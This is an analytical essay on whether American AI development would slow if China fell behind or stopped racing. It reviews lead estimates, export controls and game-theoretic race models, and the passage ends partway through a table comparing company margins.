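# Would the AI Race Slow if the Rival Fell Behind or Stopped?

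## What the race is, and what slowing it would mean

The "AI race" usually means the competition between the United States and China to build the most capable artificial intelligence. In American politics and business, the phrase also stands for the argument that if America slows down, China won't. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, gave the Senate a version of this argument in May 2023, when he warned that regulation might slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the remark and says the full argument became prominent in 2024. Both American parties now use it. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples from the White House, the Pentagon and Congress, including Senator Chuck Schumer's warning that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere".

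This kind of justification, which may be called race framing, makes American speed depend on Chinese speed. Whether the United States would slow down if China did depends on how much of the pace is rival-driven, meaning that it exists only because of the rival's position. Pace here means the rate at which the most capable models improve. The rest of the pace is self-driven and would remain even if the rival did nothing, so no change in China could remove it.

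### Companies, compute and export controls

Frontier companies train the most capable AI models of their time. The three most important in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. The better known include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the analyst Chris McGuire judged Moonshot's Kimi K3 to be probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model from any country.

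All of these companies need chips, data centers and electricity, together called compute, to train models and run them for customers. U.S. export controls limit sales of advanced chips to China and Chinese access to them elsewhere. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, called chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic made the same argument in a May 2026 paper and said it hoped for a commanding lead over China by 2028. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the controls also serve its business.

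### What "China slows down" could mean

The phrase covers three situations that call for different answers.

China could fall behind and keep racing, and something like this may have begun in late 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A rival that has fallen behind is a smaller threat, but it can catch up if the leader slows. How quickly it catches up depends on the source of its capability. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic compute, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of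 American models in research. If American companies slowed, some of the derived part would presumably slow too. On tilmanr and Schaeffer's account, the gap that matters for policy is therefore the one that would exist after an American slowdown, and today's gap is a poor guide to it.

China could also stop in a way that outsiders can verify, which would remove one assumption of the race framing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The assumptions are that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it confers a decisive advantage, that a nation's security depends on who holds that advantage, and that some other country is racing or will. A verified stop would remove only the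 last. It would also be hard to arrange. Inspectors would have to monitor dozens of developers, and open weights already released would remain available. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, nonetheless wants the United States to pause and seek a deal with China. If the deal fails and China seems determined to race, Lifland would have American development resume as slowly as it can without losing.

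Or every competitor could stop, including the American ones. This goes much further than China alone stopping, because an American company that no longer feared China would still have domestic competitors close behind it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), treats coordination among companies in democratic countries as a separate step from coordination with authoritarian governments, and notes that some useful forms of coordination among companies are legally difficult without government support.

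Advocates of racing tend to see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version, each country scores 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it alone holds back. (Only the order of the numbers matters.) Racing scores higher whether the rival races (2 to 0) or holds back (4 to 3), so with these scores a Chinese stop would give the United States no reason to slow. A country would stop in response to its rival stopping only if it preferred mutual restraint to winning alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race, partly because they think racing endangers the winner too.

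### What would slow

The word "slow" is as loose as "China slows down". In the strict sense, it means that model capability improves more slowly. Epoch AI, a research organization, tracks capability with an index that combines results into a single score. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason through a problem before answering, compared with 6 for models without that ability. If the frontier score leveled off, the race would have slowed in this sense, whatever happened to budgets.

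Spending on AI and the pace of frontier research can move separately. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that companies devote to it, while they go on deploying AI. Under such a cap, capital spending on data centers could continue or even grow, with the new machines serving customers. Research can also advance with less spending. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an essay on why American models have pulled ahead again, the Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁, 2026) credits China's developers with coming very close to the American frontier on much less compute, through better algorithms and more efficient training.

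A company can also slow by giving more time to safety work before it trains or releases its next model. Amodei largely uses "pacing" in this sense, with companies continuing to train models but taking adequate time to align them (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. Such a delay need not reduce spending, and it lowers the pace only if the company doesn't make up the time. Parrack suggests that taking more care might lose no time overall, since OpenAI has already lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. This assumes that more caution would have prevented those losses, which is a reasonable guess.

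### How far ahead the United States is

Amodei says the lead over Chinese models is "rarely more than 6-12 months" and that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Epoch AI found that the gap averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14.

More recent measurements come out lower. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between the release of the first publicly available proprietary model to match an open-weight model's score and the release of the open-weight model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind by December 3, only because 29 days had passed. Any such figure grows by a day every day until the next strong release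 and then drops, so an estimate depends a good deal on its date. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) describes a related difficulty. Two models rarely have identical scores, so an analyst must either compare the trailing model with the next frontier model above or below it, which misstates the gap in one direction or the other, or fit smooth curves to both countries' releases.

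A rival's lag in months also shrinks when the frontier speeds up, even if the gap in ability stays the same. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 index points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months of progress. Different samples and methods may account for some of the discrepancy, but a frontier that moved faster in 2026 than before would also produce it.

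Comparisons of scores at a single moment vary even more. Caixin Global (2026) relays a 2.7% performance gap from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3% in October. Qi cites a much larger gap from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, in twelfth place, at 47. The Kimi model had ranked fourth before the firm revised its tests in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. Qi thinks the older tests had hidden the difference. Government tests of hacking ability support this reading. In July, Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, in the *UK AISI / CAISI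 Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) by NIST and its British partner. The fairest summary for the end of 2026 seems to be a lead of between three months and a year, wider on long and difficult tasks. This estimate leaves out unreleased models, which might widen the lead.

Measured in compute, the lead is far larger. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and describes this as a lead of several years. But compute is an input to research, and a lead in compute produces a smaller lead in capability for three reasons. First, American compute is spread over several companies, so a leading American developer has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Second, research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute. Parrack estimates that the 3.5-fold advantage makes research perhaps 1.9 times as fast, which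 is roughly the square root. Third, the follower needs less effort to make each discovery. Arbel and Tokson point out that DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI's first one had shown that the approach worked. They also cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese developers had distilled its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

How much of the lead a slowdown would use up depends on how the lead is measured. A six-week delay that was never made up would use nearly half of Raschka's 93 days, but at most a quarter of any lead in Amodei's range. It would barely change the compute ratio.

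### Whether the race would outlast the threat

One position is that the race would go on without China because the companies' own reasons for building AI would remain. Mateusz regards the promise of profit as a major motive for the AI boom of the past decade, and the race against China as a reason that came to prominence later. Caixin Global, citing Stanford figures, puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, and those investors want a return whatever Beijing does. Each frontier company also has domestic competitors within a few months of it. AI models now help to build better AI models, a process called recursive self-improvement, and researchers have their own reasons for wanting to see what comes next. Even Amodei, who wants to slow down, cites the benefits of AI as a reason not to stop, separate from the danger of authoritarian states getting there first. Arbel and Tokson,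 who want to drop the race framing, expect that without it "normal competitive pressures would continue to hold" and development would not stall.

The other position is that governments and companies would slow down if they no longer feared losing. Many people in the industry say they want to. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that over 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first as the leading reason not to pause. Members of Congress routinely answer proposals for regulation by invoking the race. *America First* (2026) argues that the need to coordinate with China depends on the idea that China might otherwise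 overtake the United States, and that if it could not, the United States might pace AI alone. A government that no longer feared China could also bind all its domestic companies at once, so none would have to worry that another would defect.

Critics of the employees' statement replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could in theory stop themselves. The reply has some force, but it confuses a company's ability to stop alone with its willingness to stop if others do. The two sides differ most over what would happen if China verifiably stopped. If China only fell behind, people on both sides could expect the race to continue for a while. If every developer stopped, the pace would fall whichever side was right about motives.

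### A race without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson's more basic objection is that "race" is the wrong word. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but countries can keep adding military AI capabilities without reaching a final one, and an advantage gained in one country soon spreads to others. A lasting military victory would mean conquering the competitor, destroying its ability to do AI research for good, or threatening it with annihilation until it submitted. They see little more to win in commerce, where customers can switch between models and the top of the rankings changes monthly.

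They allow one possible exception, which is that a short lead might become permanent if AI's self-improvement compounded fast enough. They doubt this would happen, since returns in technology usually diminish and hardware and electricity would still limit progress. Their essay dates from May 2026, and by September Amodei was writing that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. That makes the exception harder to dismiss, though faster progress is still some way from a permanent lead.

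Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar point from the definition of a race. They argue that a race needs a goal state, and that "there is no GDP race". The only goal they can find for AI is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technological lead big enough to permit complete world domination. The race can therefore be won only if such an advantage exists.

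If no decisive advantage exists, no lead is long enough to win the race, and a China that fell two years behind might still catch up. The race could end by agreement, or because the leader decided that its lead was enough, but the race framing doesn't define how much is enough. If a decisive advantage does exist, the leader has a reason to hurry until it gets there. A weaker rival improves the leader's chances but doesn't remove that reason. Mateusz adds that being much stronger is far from being able to dictate terms, as the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq showed. Mateusz also finds that advocates of racing mostly advise getting there first without specifying what the United States should then do with its lead.

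## How a developer's speed depends on its rival: the models

Models of arms races and technology races can help distinguish how much of a developer's speed comes from its rival and how much comes from its own motives. None measures either part for AI. They show what someone has to believe about a developer to expect it to slow down when its rival does. Their predictions differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what a developer wants when nobody is close behind it.

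### Effort with and without a rival

The oldest of these models comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who spent much of his later life on the mathematics of war. In Richardson's equation a country's effort changes according to

dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g

where x is the country's own effort and y is its rival's. The coefficient k measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival, and a measures how strongly its existing effort holds it back, chiefly through cost. The last term, g, is a drive that needs no rival. Richardson had national grievances and ambitions in mind, but for an AI developer g could stand for paying customers or scientific curiosity.

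Effort stops changing when dx/dt is zero, which gives x = (k·y + g)/a. The rival-driven part is k·y/a and the self-driven part is g/a. If the rival stops, y is zero and x = g/a.

Suppose a is 1, k is 0.5, and the rival reacts with the same strength and has a drive of 1. The rival's effort then settles at y = 0.5x + 1, and solving the two equations gives x = (g + 0.5)/0.75.

| Own drive (g) | Effort while both race | Effort after the rival stops | Reduction |
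|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 4.67 | 3 | 36% |

These numbers are illustrative and not based on data about AI. The rival has the same drive in every row, but its departure removes all of the developer's effort in the first row and about a third of it in the last.

Part of the rival's effort is a reaction to the developer's. If the developer had a drive of 1 and the rival had no drive of its own, the developer would settle at 1.33 and the rival at 0.67. The developer would choose a level of 1 if it were alone, so it could explain its extra speed by pointing to a competitor working half as hard, even though that competitor was racing only because of the developer. Both could sincerely believe that they were just responding to each other.

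A stop would also take time to have its effect. Once y is zero, the distance between x and g/a shrinks at rate a, so with a equal to 1 per year it halves about every eight months. A developer that finds it hard to cut back has a small a, so it takes longer to slow down and settles at a higher level.

Richardson's equation is a better fit for China stopping than for China falling behind. It links a country's effort to its rival's effort, whereas race framing is about the rival's position. If Chinese companies spent more and still fell further behind, y (Chinese effort) would rise, and under the equation American effort would rise too.

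### The distance to the runner-up

In later models, developers make choices instead of reacting automatically as they do in Richardson's. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

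When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on Δ, the gap in capability between the leader and the runner-up:

s = Δ/e if Δ is less than e, and s = 1 otherwise

The formula follows from the runner-up's incentive to overtake. To catch up with a leader at safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to s − Δ. Winning at that level is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)·s, so it gains by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, since a higher level would lose it the race and it has no reason to choose a lower one.

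At maximum enmity, a leader with a gap of 0.25 chooses a safety level of only 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. Doubling the gap lowers that chance to 50%. At an enmity of 0.5, the same doubling raises the leader's safety level from 0.5 to complete safety. So in this model the leader slows as its rival falls behind, until it reaches complete safety and a wider gap has no further effect. A team with no competitors also chooses complete safety, because the risk of losing is the only reason to hurry in the model. In Richardson's terms, Armstrong and colleagues set g to zero.

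The gap that matters, Δ, is the leader's lead over the runner-up. American frontier companies are usually closer to one another than to Chinese ones, so the runner-up is normally American, in which case a Chinese stop would leave Δ unchanged. The effect of a rival stopping also depends on the number of teams. If capabilities are random and range from 0 to 1, and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams, 75% with three, 80% with four and 83% with five. Removing one team therefore lowers the risk by about three percentage points when there are five, but eliminates it when there are two.

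A defender of race framing could reply that American companies don't feel the same way about China as about each other. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, though they mention that it could vary. If each pursuer had its own enmity, the same reasoning would limit the leader's safety to each pursuer's gap divided by its enmity. A domestic competitor with a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.25 would hold the leader to 0.4. A Chinese rival three times as far behind, with an enmity of 1, would hold it to 0.3 and so determine the leader's safety. But if this rival stopped, the leader's safety would rise only to 0.4, because the domestic competitor would still be there.

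All of this assumes the leader knows where its rivals stand. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, revisit this result in a model of two countries where the better performer doesn't always win. They add a measure of decisiveness, meaning how reliably a lead in performance results in victory. In their model, a country with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 73% of the time when decisiveness is 5 and 98% of the time when it is 20.

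In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win. The first effect is larger unless the race is very decisive, so they conclude that open knowledge of capabilities usually lowers the risk. They also cite earlier work in which a state that overestimates its rival puts too much into capability. Estimates of the American lead vary so much that a government could defend believing either that China is close or that it is far behind.

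These models end when one developer wins. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, also discusses a perpetual race, one with no finish line. Companies in such a race still have a reason to hurry, especially when the gaps between them are small. The paper cites economic research in which these races tend to collapse into a monopoly held by the leader. The larger the gap to second place, the less the front-runner gains by trading safety for speed. This agrees with the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, and in both cases the relevant rival is whichever company is second, which need not be Chinese.

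### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much each reason for hurrying matters. The model covers three domestic companies during what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Going faster raises a company's chance of winning a commercial prize and, in the baseline, the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three companies.

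Gan asks how much a month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a company would accept it. This threshold, the company's hurdle, is

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (the price of waiting), κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's numbers the hurdle comes to about 8.3% a month. Discounting supplies 0.25 percentage points of it. Another 0.5 points come from shared risk that no company counts in full, since each of the three weighs only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The contest for the prize supplies the remaining 7.5. A common rule that set one research share for all three would leave only the 0.25, because the companies would arrive together and speed would no longer win anyone the prize.

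The next table shows what happens when Gan removes these forces one at a time, assuming a 75% or 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. Gan reports the research shares and, in the 75% column, the months for racing, no contest and the common rule. The other months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Situation | Research share, 75% risk | Months, 75% risk | Research share, 25% risk | Months, 25% risk |
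|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 50% | 18 |
| Contest, with own risk counted in full | 3.1% | 37 | 3.1% | 37 |
| No contest, shared risk uncounted | 0.33% | 55 | 5.2% | 33 |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 0.72% | 48 |

Gan measures the contest's importance by how much of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule closes when the contest is removed. At 75% risk, removing the contest first closes 91% of the difference, while removing it after the risk that companies ignore closes only 39%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates behaves as if every private gain from speed were three times as large, including its gain in the contest. Removing either force first therefore also removes the extra speed the two produce together. Gan averages the two orders, which gives 65%. At 25%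 risk, the same figures are 69%, 20% and 44%. In months, removing the contest first adds 37 of the 51 months that separate racing from the common rule at the higher risk, and about 15 of 30 at the lower one.

Removing the contest removes every competitor's influence at once, which is far more than a Chinese stop would do. Gan's model also includes only domestic companies. Two of its results are more relevant if the foreign rival is treated as one more company in the contest. With two companies instead of three, the takeoff period lasts 27.7 months instead of 18. Going from five companies to four leaves it at 14.6 months, because all of them are already at the highest research share the model allows.

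In the other result, one of the three companies nearly stops research but remains in the game. The other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%. By Gan's formula, they finish in about 20 months, only two months later than before.

These results depend on how the danger varies with the number of companies. In the baseline, Gan assumes that the industry's total risk at a given research share is the same for any number of companies and is divided among them. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the contest's contribution to the hurdle is greatest with three companies, and adding or removing one has a smaller effect than in the baseline.

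The formula can also be applied to a single company, although Gan states the result for two or more and reports no separate takeoff time for one. With N equal to 1, the contest term disappears and the hurdle is just r, the same as under the common rule. A lone company would take 69 months in the 75% case, or 55 if each company adds a fixed amount of danger. Taken at face value, these results mean a frontier company without competitors would go at about a quarter to a third of the racing speed.

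This result should not be taken at face value, because Gan leaves customer revenue out of the companies' payoff. A lone company in this model loses nothing by waiting except interest at 3% a year, which comes close to assuming that a company without a rival has no reason to hurry. For a lone company to race anyway at 75% risk, a month's delay would have to cost it 8.3% of the value of its stake, which is hard to imagine outside a crisis. At 25% risk, the threshold is 1.7% a month, or about 20% a year, and a company with fast-growing revenue and large data center bills might well lose that much.

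The contest's share is also what remains after the other two forces are accounted for. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and assumes that racing companies spend half of their compute on research and that the prize is half of the industry's value. Gan then sets κ so that the companies choose to spend half of their compute on research. Anything else that makes real companies hurry, such as revenue or pressure from investors, would be counted in the contest's share. Gan says that the inputs are illustrative and that this calibration largely determines the contest's share of the hurdle.

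Belief about the danger matters as much as belief about the rival. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and uncounted risk are enough to make three companies go faster than the assumed racing speed, even without a contest. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10%. Those estimates are for a broader question, but an executive who estimated a similar risk for the takeoff period would have little reason in this model to slow down when the contest ended. Audits like those in the White House accord of September 2026 don't change that, because they leave each company free to choose its speed.

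### A firm whose rival has stopped

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, put profits back into the model. Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or public preparation, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. (This g is unrelated to Richardson's.) There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm earns exp(αA − βA′), where A is its own capability and A′ is the other's. Its profit therefore grows at rate α as it advances and shrinks at rate β as the other firm advances, with α larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh write about firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

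Racing means moving at speed 1, and pacing means moving up with the threshold at speed g. In the equilibrium with pacing, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. It does this because catching up raises its profits without adding to the danger, which depends only on the more capable firm. Racing also shortens the leader's wait, which makes the leader more willing to wait.

A leader above the threshold pauses until safety or the follower catches up, and the two firms then pace together. If safety is too far below the threshold, the leader keeps racing permanently, because a pause would mean too much lost growth and too much danger during the wait.

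The leader's decision also depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one worked example, the leader starts at the threshold, slightly ahead of a follower that will never slow down. The leader races at once because that earns it 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit, while pacing until the follower catches up and then racing earns 0.3396. The same leader slows down if the follower would pace after catching up.

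Two firms that are level with each other and with the threshold can sustain pacing only if the danger above the threshold is high enough. Suppose that the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes, is a constant λ above the threshold, and that future profits are discounted at a rate r. If both firms pace, each one's profits grow at g(α − β), and the stream is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). If both race, profits grow at α − β until disaster, and the stream is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth at least as much when

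λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Fudenberg and Koh prove that below this cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. Above a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing by both firms is not. Between the two cutoffs, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh don't consider a firm whose rival has stopped for good, but their assumptions are enough to work the case out. The derivation here is an addition to their paper. Hold the rival's capability fixed. The firm's profit now grows at the full rate α as it advances, with nothing subtracted for the rival's progress. If r is greater than α, so that every value is finite, pacing forever is worth 1/(r − gα) for each unit of initial profit and racing forever is worth 1/(r − α + λ). The firm prefers to pace only if

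λ ≥ (1 − g)α

A firm does no better by mixing the two strategies. It can pull ahead of the threshold at a speed of at most 1 − g, so each unit of lead takes at least 1/(1 − g) units of time in danger. That unit raises the logarithm of profit by α and lowers the logarithm of the chance of survival by at least λ/(1 − g). If λ is above (1 − g)α, time above the threshold is never worth the danger. If λ is below that level, racing throughout is better than any mixture.

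The hazard above which a firm prefers pacing is higher for a lone firm than for two tied firms, because β no longer reduces the gain from moving ahead. With Fudenberg and Koh's example values of α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, and a hazard of 0.9, two tied firms get 0.40 each from pacing and 0.34 from racing, so both prefer to pace. A lone firm gets 0.50 from pacing and 0.53 from racing, so it races. At a hazard of 1, which equals (1 − g)α, the lone firm gets 0.50 from either choice and is indifferent.

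This is nearly the opposite of Gan's result. When two firms advance together, part of each one's gain cancels the other's, so they give up relatively little by holding back together. A lone firm keeps its whole gain, so it has more to lose by waiting. The lone firm's bar is the same as Fudenberg and Koh's upper cutoff, above which a leader no longer wants to race against a rival that never slows. With a constant hazard, then, a firm makes the same choice whether its rival always races or has stopped, and only a rival that will slow down with it makes it go slower.

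The result assumes that α stays the same after the rival leaves. If a company's customers had nowhere else to go, a better model might bring in little extra money. In that case α would fall, and so would the hazard at which the company starts to pace. Economists disagree about how strong an incentive to innovate remains for firms without competitors. The firms in the model also care about disaster only because it ends their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about harm to others would be easier to slow down. Faster progress on safety would also help. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the hazard at which a lone firm starts to pace would fall from 1 to 0.2.

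Mutual restraint is harder when firms can't see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm builds a model and when the other firm can see it. At intermediate levels of danger, joint pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. With a longer delay, a firm can build up a lasting lead before its competitor knows to respond. Even a real Chinese slowdown would therefore do less to slow American companies if they couldn't observe it. Outside evaluators who could see models before their release would shorten the delay.

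### A rival that falls behind and keeps going

Falling behind may also change how a state behaves. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that can use a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners to gamble for the advantage. In that case, the shared danger would fall if the laggard caught up. A leader that expects such a gamble has some reason to hurry too.

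There is a little experimental evidence on this. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other player did. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end received 100 points. A player who won or tied could lose everything in a setback, and the chance of this rose with the proportion of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

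Fernández Domingos and Han had expected players to choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. The findings about position come from later, exploratory analysis. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each further step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. The other player's behavior had a larger effect. When players were about level, those who had chosen Safe while the other player chose Unsafe had roughly 80% higher odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round, enough to turn a 50% chance into 65%.

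The effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. It also reverses after a player chooses Unsafe, when being ahead makes another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. In the simpler analyses that ignore this interaction, position either made no difference or players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often on average. The response to the other player's last move is much more robust.

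The experiment gives modest support to the worry that if China fell behind but kept racing, it would take more risks and the leader would then do the same. It is weaker evidence on whether a rival's lag would slow the leader. Every participant had an opponent, so the experiment didn't measure how fast people go alone, and the extra points for Unsafe would have tempted a lone player too. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risks, unlike the shared disasters in the theoretical models. And a race of nine or ten rounds between strangers gives little chance for one side to fall too far behind to win, which is the situation that matters most over the longer term.

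A rival that will lose whatever it does has a reason to stop altogether, in a way that the leader can see. The leader, no longer afraid of being overtaken, can then slow down and reduce the danger to both. Suppose that the leader's AI would cause a disaster with a probability of 30% if the leader hurried and 10% if it took its time, and that the laggard values its own success at 1, the leader's at 0.2 and a disaster at 0. Stopping is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to the laggard, while racing without any hope of winning is worth 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so it should stop.

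The argument holds only if the laggard is almost certain to lose. With the same numbers, and the same 30% danger if the laggard won by racing, even a 7% chance of winning makes racing the better choice. The leader also has to believe that the stop is real, that it would still win after a delay, and that the delay would make its AI safer. Export controls might push China toward a hopeless position, but they might also make it see an American victory as worse. If the laggard in the example valued the leader's success at 0.1, a 3% chance of winning would be enough to justify racing.

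Second place would also have to be worthless, and for AI companies it isn't. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower races partly because its profits grow as it catches up, and Chinese developers earn money from models that are some months behind the best. A leader could try to make stopping worth more. *The IAEA Solution*, a model from the research organization GovAI, considers a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard would then get part of what it had hoped to gain by racing, which makes the pact more plausible than stopping for nothing.

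## Competition among American companies, and whether their pace has followed China's

If every Chinese developer stopped tomorrow, the United States would still have at least three frontier companies within a few weeks or months of each other. A company that slowed on its own would soon be selling an older model than its domestic competitors, and its customers could easily leave. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, notes that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon have said publicly that they don't mind others leading at the frontier. Each company wants to direct customers to whichever model suits the job, and each is a large investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they would lose little by moving business from a slower company to a faster one.

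Researchers can leave too. When OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) quoted Karpathy as saying that the next few years at the frontier would be "especially formative". Someone with that motive has a reason to avoid a company that is falling behind. But racing can drive people away. Jacob Coxon trained models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and changed companies partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*. In September 2026 Coxon left Anthropic in protest at the race, two months before any of Coxon's shares would have vested.

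### How close the companies are

From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 18 models set a new high on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI made 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google two. The lead passed from one company to another nine times.

OpenAI lost first place four times before 2026 and took it back after 40, 84, 16 and 23 days. Training a frontier model takes longer than 16 days, so OpenAI must have had its quick replies nearly ready. These replies suggest that competitors affect when a company releases a model, but they are weaker evidence that competitors affect how fast it builds one. Releases also cluster. In November 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each released a leading model within 11 days, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so on February 5, 2026.

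The next table compares the leader's margin over its nearest American and nearest Chinese competitors, in index points, on six dates.

| Date | Leader | Margin over nearest American competitor | Margin over nearest Chinese competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2023 | OpenAI | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| December 31, 2024 | OpenAI | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| January 20, 2025 | OpenAI | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| December 31, 2025 | OpenAI | 2.0 | 8.6 |
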